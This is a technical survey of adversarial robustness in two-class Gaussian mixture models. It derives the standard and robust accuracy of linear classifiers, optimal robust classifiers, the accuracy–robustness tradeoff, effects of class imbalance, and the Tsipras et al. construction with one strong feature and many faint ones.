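# Adversarial robustness, accuracy and sample size in Gaussian mixture models

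## The Gaussian mixture model and how robustness is measured in it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The subject became prominent in deep learning after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, left it at 51%. Linear classifiers failed in the same way.

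*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that starts with linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, and the weights are of similar size, the 784 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 28 times a single effect (the square root of 784). The paper's linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under adversarial changes with ε = 0.25.

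They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly. That claim is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response between an image and its adversarial version passes through many linear pieces, whereas the argument assumes one. The explanation is correct for linear classifiers, and it gives exact error rates if the data are Gaussian.

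### The model and the attacker

In a two-class Gaussian mixture, each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and an input x of d numbers. The input comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, so the data form two clouds of the same shape, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. In the spherical case, Σ = σ²I, so every coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation σ. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) brought this model into the study of robustness in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using spherical clouds and equally likely labels.

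The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and the attack budget ε limits the size of δ in some norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets every coordinate change by up to ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. The same ε allows a much larger change under ℓ∞ when the dimension d is large, because changing every coordinate by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira et al., 2023) give ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 as enough to wreck the predictions of ordinarily trained models.

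Two error rates follow. Standard error is the probability that the classifier f mislabels a fresh, unaltered input. Robust error is the probability that some allowed change makes it do so:

standard error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

Standard accuracy is one minus standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that standard error is robust error with ε = 0. They also note that one can minimise standard error by picking the most likely label for each point separately, but robust error depends on the labels the classifier gives throughout the neighbourhood of a point, so the labels can't be chosen independently.

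The definition keeps the label y fixed however the attacker perturbs the point. A large enough δ can move a point from one Gaussian to the middle of the other, and it still counts as an error if the classifier changes its answer. This hardly matters when the attacker's budget is small, but when the budget is large, no classifier can be robust under this definition.

### The accuracy of a linear classifier under attack

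A linear classifier sign(w·x) is right when the score y(w·x) is positive. After the attack the score is

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ,

and the attacker controls only the last term. Under an ℓ∞ budget the most damaging choice is to move each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Coordinate i then costs ε|wᵢ|, and the total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker does best to push straight against w, which costs ε‖w‖₂; by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other change of that length costs more. For a general norm the largest possible loss is ε‖w‖_dual, where the dual norm ‖w‖_dual is by definition the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1. So the classifier withstands every allowed change to x exactly when

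y(w·x) > ε‖w‖_dual.

The worst change δ depends on w and y but not on x, so the same δ is the best attack on every point in a class.

The rest is a calculation with a single normal variable. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, so y(w·x) has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw). Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖_Σ )

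robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual) / ‖w‖_Σ )

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) and *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) both give these formulas. They hold for any proportions of the two classes because the two Gaussians lie symmetrically on either side of the boundary. Multiplying w by a positive constant does not change them.

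For spherical clouds, an ℓ2 attack reduces the argument of Φ by ε/σ, whatever the direction of w, while an ℓ∞ attack reduces it by (ε/σ) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √d, when all the weights have equal size. A classifier that combines weak evidence from many coordinates is therefore the most exposed to ℓ∞ attacks.

In one example, d = 100, σ = 1, the mean μ has length 2, and the classifier uses w = μ, which gives the highest standard accuracy.

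| Mean vector μ | Standard accuracy | Robust, ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in all 100 coordinates | 97.7% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 in one coordinate, 0 in the rest | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.4% |

No choice of w can bring the robust error below 50%, because with ε = 0.2 the attacker can cancel the whole of μ and move both clouds to the origin, where they are indistinguishable. Dan and colleagues use the same construction with a mean of length 6 and ε = 6/√d. The standard error is then about one in a billion for both the spread-out and the concentrated mean. The lowest achievable robust error is one half for the spread-out mean, while for the concentrated mean it approaches the standard error as d grows. The distance between the clouds therefore determines how hard standard classification is, but it can be almost useless for predicting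 how hard robust classification is.

### Adversarial training of a linear model

Ordinary training chooses w to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(y(w·x)) over the n training examples, where ℓ is convex and decreasing. A common choice is the logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Adversarial training replaces each training input with the allowed modification of it that gives the highest loss, which puts a maximisation inside the minimisation. For a neural network, this inner problem has no closed-form solution, so practitioners approximate it by projected gradient descent, taking repeated small steps that raise the loss and moving the input back within the budget whenever it leaves.

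For a linear model the previous derivation already contains the answer. The loss is highest where the score is lowest, and the lowest score is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_dual. Adversarial training therefore amounts to

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖_dual ).

The attacker no longer appears in the problem. The loss is convex in w for each fixed set of changes, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi can use standard descent methods to reach a global minimum whenever a finite one exists.

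Goodfellow and colleagues had derived the logistic version for ℓ∞ attacks, with ‖w‖₁ as the penalty. (Their printed formula multiplies the penalty by y, which must be a slip, since the attack lowers the score in both classes.) It resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training cost, but here the penalty sits inside the loss. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 1. The attack then raises the logistic loss from 0.31 to 0.69 for an example with a score of 1, but only from 0.00005 to 0.00012 for an example with a score of 10. The penalty therefore almost disappears once the model classifies the training data confidently, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. If the model already fits poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

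The person training the model chooses the budget in this formula, and it need not match the attacker's. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses separate symbols for the training budget and the test budget. The gap between them matters when deciding how cautious to be in training.

### Two scalings

Theorems about high-dimensional data need a rule for how μ, σ and ε change as d grows. Papers use two such rules, and readers can easily mistake a result proved under one for a result about the other.

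Schmidt and colleagues set ‖μ‖₂ = √d and let σ be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For example, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, which is half of d^(1/4), the mean has length 100. A typical coordinate of μ then has size 1, while the noise in it has standard deviation 5. One coordinate alone barely helps predict the label, but with all of them combined, the average score is 20 standard deviations from the boundary and the best classifier practically never errs. A single training example is enough for good standard accuracy. Setting w = yx gives w·μ of about 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ of about 510, so the accuracy is roughly Φ(3.9), above 99.99%. Dan and colleagues call this regime "low-noise by design".

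In the other scaling, ‖μ‖₂ and σ stay of order one. Taheri and colleagues let ‖μ‖₂ tend to 1 and keep the eigenvalues of Σ between fixed bounds; Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi make a similar assumption. With ‖μ‖₂ = σ = 1, someone who knew μ exactly would reach a standard accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% for any d. But at d = 10,000 the classifier w = yx, built from one training example, is right only about half the time, so the number of samples has to grow with the dimension. Both papers hold the sampling ratio α = n/d fixed (they write it as δ). The ℓ∞ budget has to shrink like 1/√d, because when the mean is spread over all the coordinates, each entry of μ is about 1/√d in size, and a constant budget would let the attacker erase it.

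| | Schmidt and colleagues | Taheri and colleagues; Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi |
|---|---|---|
| Length of μ | √d | order one |
| Noise σ | up to order d^(1/4) | order one |
| ℓ∞ budget (spread-out mean) | constant, at most 1/4 | order 1/√d |
| Training samples | from one to order √d | αd |
| Lowest standard error as d grows | tends to zero | stays above zero |

The two scalings are easier to compare after dividing every input in the first by √d, which changes no accuracy because μ, σ and ε all shrink by the same factor. The mean then has length 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is of order 1/√d, as in the second scaling. Only the noise differs, with σ falling like d^(−1/4) in the first scaling and staying constant in the second. In the example with d = 10,000, σ is 0.05 in the first and 1 in the second.

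This is why the low-noise scaling suits questions about learning. The classifier w = μ has a robust accuracy of Φ((100 − 25)/5) = Φ(15) with the same d and σ, a mean whose entries are all ±1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, so it almost never fails under attack either. Since an excellent robust classifier exists, the only difficulty is finding it from the data.

### Three claims

Three claims about robustness use these definitions. Schmidt and colleagues proved that low robust error can require far more training examples than low standard error. Their result concerns finite data and matters less as the training set grows. Dobriban and colleagues proved that in some mixtures no classifier attains both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness even with unlimited data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, as well as Taheri and colleagues,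 derived the exact standard and robust error that adversarial training of a linear model reaches when n and d grow in proportion. These results apply only to that training method, so a different method might do better on the same data.

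## The best possible robust classifier and when it differs from the most accurate one

Suppose we know the two Gaussians exactly, so no error comes from limited data. The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest standard error, and the optimal robust classifier is the one with the lowest robust error for a given attack budget. If a single classifier is both, maximizing robustness does not reduce accuracy; otherwise, there is a trade-off between the two.

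### Pairs of points that the attacker can confuse

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from the fact that if an attacker can turn an input from class +1 and an input from class −1 into the same point, any classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs, because it gives only one answer at that point. So if the classes can be paired off so that many of the pairs are confusable in this way, every classifier must have a large robust error.

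Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to pair up two distributions. Here a pair costs 0 if the attacker can merge its two points and 1 if not. Writing C for the lowest achievable average cost, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for equally likely classes,

lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2.

In a small example, class +1 has inputs at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, class −1 has inputs at 0.8, 3 and 9, and ε = 0.5. The attacker can merge two inputs that are at most 1 apart. The input at 0.8 is close enough to both 0 and 1, but it can be paired with only one of them, and no other inputs from opposite classes are close enough to merge. At most one pair in three is therefore confusable, so C = 2/3 and the lowest robust error is 1/6. A classifier that mislabels the input at 0.8 and gets the other five right under attack achieves this error.

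The robust error can't be lower than (1 − C)/2, which is easy to show. The harder part of the theorem is that, under mild technical conditions, some classifier always attains this bound. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so Bhagoji and colleagues could also apply it to image datasets.

### The theorem for two Gaussians

For two Gaussians there are infinitely many pairings and classifiers, too many to check one by one. The proof instead finds one attack and one classifier that give the same value.

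The attack is very simple. The attacker subtracts a fixed vector s from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The result is another Gaussian mixture with the same covariance and with means ±(μ − s). On this mixture no classifier can beat the Bayes classifier, whose error with balanced classes is Φ(−D(μ − s)), where

D(m) = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

is the length of m in units of the noise. The attacker picks the allowed shift s\* that makes D(μ − s) as small as possible. Every classifier, linear or not, therefore has a robust error of at least Φ(−D(μ − s\*)).

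The classifier is the Bayes classifier for the moved means, w = Σ⁻¹(μ − s\*). The robust accuracy formula for linear classifiers gives it an accuracy of Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual)/‖w‖_Σ). Because the budget set is convex and s\* is its nearest point to μ as measured by D, no allowed shift reaches further in the direction w than s\*, so ε‖w‖_dual = w·s\*. The numerator is therefore w·(μ − s\*) = D(μ − s\*)², and the denominator is D(μ − s\*). The robust accuracy is Φ(D(μ − s\*)), so the robust error equals the lower bound from the attack.

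Since the two values agree, both the attack and the classifier are optimal. Even a deep network would do no better against this attack. The optimal robust classifier is the ordinary Bayes classifier for a problem in which the attacker has moved the means as close together as the budget allows. Robustness reduces accuracy only if moving the means changes the direction of w.

### ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks

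For spherical clouds and an ℓ2 budget smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the best shift, s\* = εμ/‖μ‖₂, points straight at the other mean. The moved mean, (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ, has the same direction as μ. Rescaling w doesn't change any predictions, so w = μ has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, and there is no trade-off. The attack still lowers this classifier's accuracy from Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ) to Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).

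Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can change every coordinate separately. The best move is to push each coordinate of the mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero if it gets there. The moved mean has coordinates

mᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It removes every coordinate of the mean smaller than ε, because the attacker can erase that coordinate's information about the label. It also changes the relative weights of the coordinates that remain. With ε = 0.2, means of 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio of their weights goes from 1:2 to 1:4.

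The effect can be large. Let σ = 1, and let the mean have one coordinate of 2 and 400 coordinates of 0.1. The strong coordinate contributes 4 to ‖μ‖₂², and the weak ones together contribute another 4. The Bayes classifier w = μ uses all of them and has a standard accuracy of Φ(√8) = 99.8%. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can lower its score by ε‖μ‖₁ = 0.2 × 42 = 8.4, which is more than the average score of 8, so its robust accuracy is only 44%. The optimal robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, 2 points lower than the Bayes classifier's, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.8) = 96.4%, 52 points higher.

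| Budget ε | Bayes classifier, robust accuracy | Optimal robust classifier, standard accuracy | Optimal robust classifier, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

D(m) falls fastest when the budget is small. Near ε = 0 the attacker can push all 401 coordinates, and D(m) falls by about 15 per unit of ε. Beyond ε = 0.1 the attacker can push only the strong coordinate further, and the rate drops to 1. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the difference between the best robust classifier and the most accurate one entirely to a mismatch between the noise and the budget. The noise is spherical, so Euclidean distance determines how well the classes can be separated, while the budget limits the largest change to any coordinate. If the noise and the budget have the same shape, as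 with spherical noise and an ℓ2 budget, the same classifier is optimal for every ε.

### When robustness costs no accuracy

A mismatch in shape makes a trade-off possible but doesn't guarantee one. The previous section's example, with a mean of 0.2 in all 100 coordinates, has no trade-off. Soft-thresholding with ε = 0.1 reduces every coordinate of the mean to 0.1, so the direction stays the same and w = μ remains optimal. The attack still lowers its accuracy by more than 13 points, but no classifier could avoid that loss. A problem can therefore be very vulnerable to attack without having a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

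Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the exact condition for ℓ∞ attacks, balanced classes and any covariance. The Bayes classifier is also the optimal robust classifier if and only if there is a constant c ≥ ε such that

- every coordinate with a non-zero Bayes weight has |μᵢ| = c, and the weight has the same sign as μᵢ;
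- every coordinate with a Bayes weight of zero has |μᵢ| ≤ c.

With independent noise, this means all the non-zero coordinates of the mean must be equally large. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice, so they expect some trade-off in nearly every natural problem.

Correlated noise can also remove a trade-off, though. Suppose two coordinates have means 1 and 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1. If the noise is independent, the two optimal classifiers differ because the means are unequal. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, the second coordinate is half the first plus noise unrelated to the label, so the Bayes classifier gives it no weight. The condition then holds with c = 1, and there is no trade-off for any budget below 1.

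Correlated or uneven noise can also create a trade-off under ℓ2 attacks. For balanced classes, the theorem on moved means implies that the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier agree only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is always true for spherical noise. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate is more informative because its mean is twice its standard deviation, but an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift that mean to zero. The Bayes classifier gives this coordinate a large weight and has a standard accuracy of 98.7% and a robust accuracy of 67.2%. The optimal robust classifier has a standard accuracy of 89.5% and a robust accuracy of 83.5%.

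For balanced classes and small ℓ∞ budgets ε, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that the optimal robust classifier loses at most order ε² in standard accuracy. The loss is this small because the Bayes direction maximises standard accuracy, and near a maximum a small turn of w has almost no effect. In the example with 400 weak coordinates, standard accuracy falls by 0.12 percentage points at a budget of 0.05, compared with their upper bound of 0.37.

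They take this as a sign that nearly perfect accuracy and robustness are compatible in theory when ε is small, even though practical algorithms rarely achieve both. But ε must be quite small when there are many weak coordinates. Among other things, the theorem requires that the attack remove at most half of the Bayes classifier's average score, which limits ε to about 0.095 in this example. At ε = 0.1 the loss is already 2 points, because the optimal robust classifier no longer uses coordinates that account for half of the mean's squared length.

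### Unequal classes

With spherical clouds and ℓ2 attacks, a trade-off appears as soon as one class is more common than the other. Dobriban and colleagues derived the optimal robust classifier for this case. Let σ = 1, let π be the share of class +1, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive if class +1 is the minority. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 when

x·μ > q/2,

and for ε < ‖μ‖₂ the optimal robust classifier predicts +1 when

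(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) x·μ > q/2.

The direction is the same, but the threshold moves further from the centre of the majority class. After the attacker has moved the means closer together, an input is weaker evidence of its label, so it takes a more extreme input to outweigh the majority class's higher prior probability. If the classes are balanced, q = 0 and both thresholds are at zero.

In the example that Dobriban and colleagues plot, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and π = 0.2. The shift halves the length of the mean and doubles the threshold, from 0.69 to 1.39.

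| Threshold on x·μ | Standard error | Robust error | Standard error on minority class | Standard error on majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.39 (optimal robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65.0% | 0.9% |
| None (always predict majority) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than a rule that always predicts the majority class, and the optimal robust classifier beats that rule by only 1.4 points. The thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 form the trade-off curve, along which lowering one error raises the other. Any threshold outside this range is worse on both measures than some threshold within it. The curve is steep at the Bayes end, where raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 adds 0.6 points of standard error but removes 1.7 points of robust error, out of a possible 2.2.

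No classifier of any kind lies below this curve. To prove this, Dobriban and colleagues consider the region where a classifier outputs −1. An input of class +1 is misclassified under attack if it lies within ε of that region, so the attack in effect thickens the region by ε on all sides. A robust classifier therefore needs regions that gain little probability when thickened. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces gain the least of all sets with a given probability under a spherical Gaussian. In one dimension, for example, the set x > 1.28 has a probability of 10% under a standard normal distribution, and thickening it by 0.5 raises this to 21.7%. The same thickening raises the probability of two symmetric tails from a total of 10% to 25.2%.

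The proof starts from an arbitrary classifier and replaces the region where it answers −1 with a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to μ and which has the same probability under the +1 Gaussian. It replaces the region where the classifier answers +1 in the same way, using the −1 Gaussian. Neither replacement raises the standard or the robust error. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the best test between two hypotheses, the two half-spaces meet or overlap, so no point is left without a label. Trimming any overlap back to a common threshold raises neither error. So for every classifier there is a threshold on x·μ that is at least as good on both measures, and varying the threshold produces the whole curve.

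For ℓ∞ attacks on unequal classes, Dobriban and colleagues showed that soft-thresholding the mean and keeping q/2 as the threshold is optimal among linear classifiers. They were unsure whether optimal transport methods could handle unequal classes. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues then extended the result to all classifiers with a short proof adapted from Dan and colleagues. The proof uses the same fixed shift as the balanced case and does not require equal classes. The shifted data form an ordinary mixture with the original proportions, and the Bayes classifier for that mixture has a robust error on the original data equal to its standard error on the shifted data.

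They also found that the optimal robust classifier's standard error can have a local minimum when the classes are balanced. The Bayes classifier's standard error is highest there, because knowing which class is more common can only help it. With one informative coordinate of mean 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.6, the optimal robust classifier has a standard error of 15.9% for balanced classes, 17.1% when the minority share is 30%, and 15.6% when it is 20%. If all the coordinates of the mean are equally large and the noise is independent with equal variance, the local minimum appears once the budget exceeds half of a coordinate's mean. With a large budget, the classifier gives so much weight to the class proportions that a mild imbalance increases its error on clean data.

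### The accuracy gap between the classes

The table above also shows who bears the cost. The optimal robust classifier is wrong on 65% of clean minority inputs, compared with 38% for the Bayes classifier, while its error on the majority falls. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, proved that this holds for Gaussian mixtures in general, with any shared covariance and any ℓp budget. For spherical clouds with σ = 1, moved mean m and R majority examples for every minority example, the standard errors of the optimal robust classifier are

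minority: Φ( −m·μ/‖m‖₂ + ln R/(2‖m‖₂) )

majority: Φ( −m·μ/‖m‖₂ − ln R/(2‖m‖₂) ).

Setting m = μ gives the errors of the Bayes classifier. If m points in a different direction from μ, the term m·μ/‖m‖₂ is smaller than ‖μ‖₂, which raises the error on both classes. Because m is shorter than μ, the term with ln R is larger, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's. Hu and colleagues show that whenever R > 1, the gap in accuracy between the classes is wider for the optimal robust classifier than for the Bayes classifier. The extra gap grows with R as long as the minority's error stays below 50%.

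They give an example with four coordinates of mean 1, 48 of mean 0.5, ε = 0.75 and R = e², or about 7.4. The Bayes classifier is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of the clean inputs in each class. The optimal robust classifier is also wrong on fewer than 0.1% of the clean majority inputs, but it is wrong on half of the clean minority inputs. The example is extreme because the attack reduces the length of the mean from 4 to 0.5, leaving hardly any signal. The optimal robust classifier has a robust error of 11.7%, barely better than the 11.9% from always predicting the majority, so its errors on the minority are unsurprising.

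The widening gap also depends on the Gaussian's thin tails. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis for ℓ∞ attacks on data with independent Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often. If the imbalance is large enough, both the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier label every input as the majority class, so robustness doesn't change the gap. If the means are far enough apart, robustness narrows the gap. In their experiments, adversarial training widened the gap on unbalanced versions of synthetic Gaussian data and MNIST, and widened it more as the imbalance grew. But on two classes of CIFAR-10, the extra gap almost disappeared at the higher imbalance ratios.

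### Three classes

With a third class in the middle, the optimal robust classifier can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussians along a line and consider classifiers that divide the line into three intervals, one per class. If the middle interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can move any point in it into a neighbouring interval. The classifier then misclassifies every middle-class input under attack, and the interval only takes space from the outer classes. The best middle interval is therefore either empty or wider than 2ε.

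For example, suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.3, and the outer classes are equally common. If the middle class makes up 41% of the data, the best robust classifier of this kind never predicts it, even though it is the largest class. At 42%, the best one predicts it everywhere between −1.43 and 1.43. The Bayes classifier hardly changes, with the upper end of its middle interval moving from 0.83 to 0.87.

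Near such a point, two very different classifiers have almost the same robust error, so a tiny mistake in estimating the class proportions can change which one appears better. Dobriban and colleagues conjectured that no classifier does better than the best three-interval one. They proved this for classifiers that either never predict the middle class or keep the outer regions more than 2ε apart, and for all classifiers when the middle class is sufficiently rare.

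### Low-dimensional structure

In the examples with many weak coordinates, the noise in each coordinate is independent. In real data, coordinates such as neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and data with few underlying degrees of freedom behave quite differently from these examples.

In the simplest case, some coordinates are zero for every input. A classifier that gives weight to those coordinates is no more accurate on clean data, but an attacker can change its answer by perturbing them. Dobriban and colleagues prove that ignoring such coordinates never raises the robust error, for any norm and any distribution.

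Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, show that the trade-off shrinks when inputs are generated from a small number of hidden variables, and that a classifier can then be nearly optimal in both standard and robust accuracy. A linear version with balanced classes shows why. Let z be a vector of k hidden variables drawn from a Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance I, and let the classifier see x = Wz, where W is a d × k matrix with d much larger than k. The classifier can recover z from x by least squares and then apply the Bayes rule sign(μ·z). Any part of an attack δ that is perpendicular to the k-dimensional space of possible inputs has no effect on the recovered z. The rest moves z by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ_min(W), where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, the least factor by which W stretches any vector. The attack therefore lowers accuracy from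 Φ(‖μ‖₂) to no less than Φ(‖μ‖₂ − ‖δ‖₂/σ_min(W)). No classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the Bayes classifier's standard accuracy, so if σ_min(W) is large compared with ‖δ‖₂, this classifier is close to the best possible on both measures.

With k = 10, d = 10,000 and independent standard normal entries in W, σ_min(W) is about 97, so an ℓ2 attack of length 1 moves z by only about 0.01. An ℓ∞ attack is more dangerous, because changing all 10,000 coordinates by ε gives a change of length 100ε, which can move z by about ε. Even so, the hidden-variable model is much more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than a model with independent noise. Suppose that ‖μ‖₂ = 2, so the standard accuracy is 97.7%. If the same total signal were spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, each coordinate would have a mean of 0.02, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 would erase the signal.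 In the hidden-variable model, the noise in each coordinate is about three times as large, so a comparable budget is 0.06, and the robust accuracy is still at least 97.4%. The same ten noisy variables determine all 10,000 coordinates, so adding more coordinates doesn't average the noise away. To reach the same accuracy, a typical coordinate therefore has to carry a much stronger signal, which a small change can't reverse.

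## Features that raise accuracy but fail under attack

In the earlier examples with one strong coordinate and many weak ones, the optimal robust classifier lost a few points of standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a version with a larger tradeoff, in which a classifier with near-perfect standard accuracy has almost no robust accuracy.

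### One strong feature and many faint ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent and normal, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is of order 1/√d. Because x₁ is always +1 or −1, the model is not quite a Gaussian mixture, and an attacker must change x₁ by more than 1 to flip its sign.

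With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, while one that uses a single faint feature is right only Φ(0.03) = 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 faint features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, because the independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches y with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%. In general, the accuracy is Φ(η√d), which exceeds 99% whenever η is at least 3/√d.

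An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each faint feature, moving its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the faint features is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The change to each feature is tiny compared with the noise, but averaging preserves it because every faint feature shifts by the same amount. The same attack moves x₁ only from 1 to 0.94.

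The Bayes classifier combines x₁ with the faint features. Its standard accuracy is 99.95%, but its robust accuracy is about 0.5%. Even a budget of η is enough to move the means of all the faint features to zero. Only x₁ is then informative, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p.

### The limit on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

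δp/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η or more. The proof needs only the attack just described, which leaves x₁ alone and gives the faint features the distribution that belongs to the other class. Say that x₁ and the faint features agree if x₁ has the same sign as the mean of the faint features' distribution.

| | Share of clean inputs | Correct label, clean | Share of attacked inputs | Correct label, attacked |
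|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and faint features agree | p | the one both indicate | 1 − p | the opposite one |
| x₁ and faint features disagree | 1 − p | the one the faint features indicate | p | the one x₁ indicates |

Inputs with x₁ = +1 and faint features of mean −η have the same distribution before and after the attack, so the classifier outputs −1 equally often in both cases. The correct label for these inputs is −1 before the attack and +1 after it, so every output that is right under attack is an error on clean data. Such disagreements between x₁ and the faint features are p/(1 − p) times as common under attack, so they add p/(1 − p) times as much to the accuracy under attack as to the standard error. When x₁ and the faint features agree, the factor is (1 − p)/p, which is no larger because p is at least one half. Since the standard error is at most δ, the accuracy under attack is at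 most pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ attains it. Classifiers with higher standard accuracy can come close to the bound too. For example, one that uses x₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the faint features on the rest has about 99% standard accuracy and about 19% robust accuracy.

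Giving up five points of standard accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%, which is a good trade for anyone who cares about robustness. With p = 0.99, giving up one point raises robust accuracy to 99%.

The argument does not depend on the features being normally distributed. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, replaces the faint Gaussian features with any pair of distributions that the attack can swap, and the conflict remains. Liu also derives a bound of the same form for quantum classifiers. The Gaussian model adds an explanation of why a small attack can swap the distributions, which is that the evidence is spread over very many features.

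### What training does with the faint features

The theorem limits every classifier's performance but doesn't determine which classifier training will produce. Tsipras and colleagues work this out for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) plus a penalty on the squared length of w. They assume unlimited data, η of at least 4/√d, p of at most 0.975 and a penalty tuned so that w has length 1. Standard training gives a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% against perturbations of up to 2η. Adversarial training gives a standard and robust accuracy of p.

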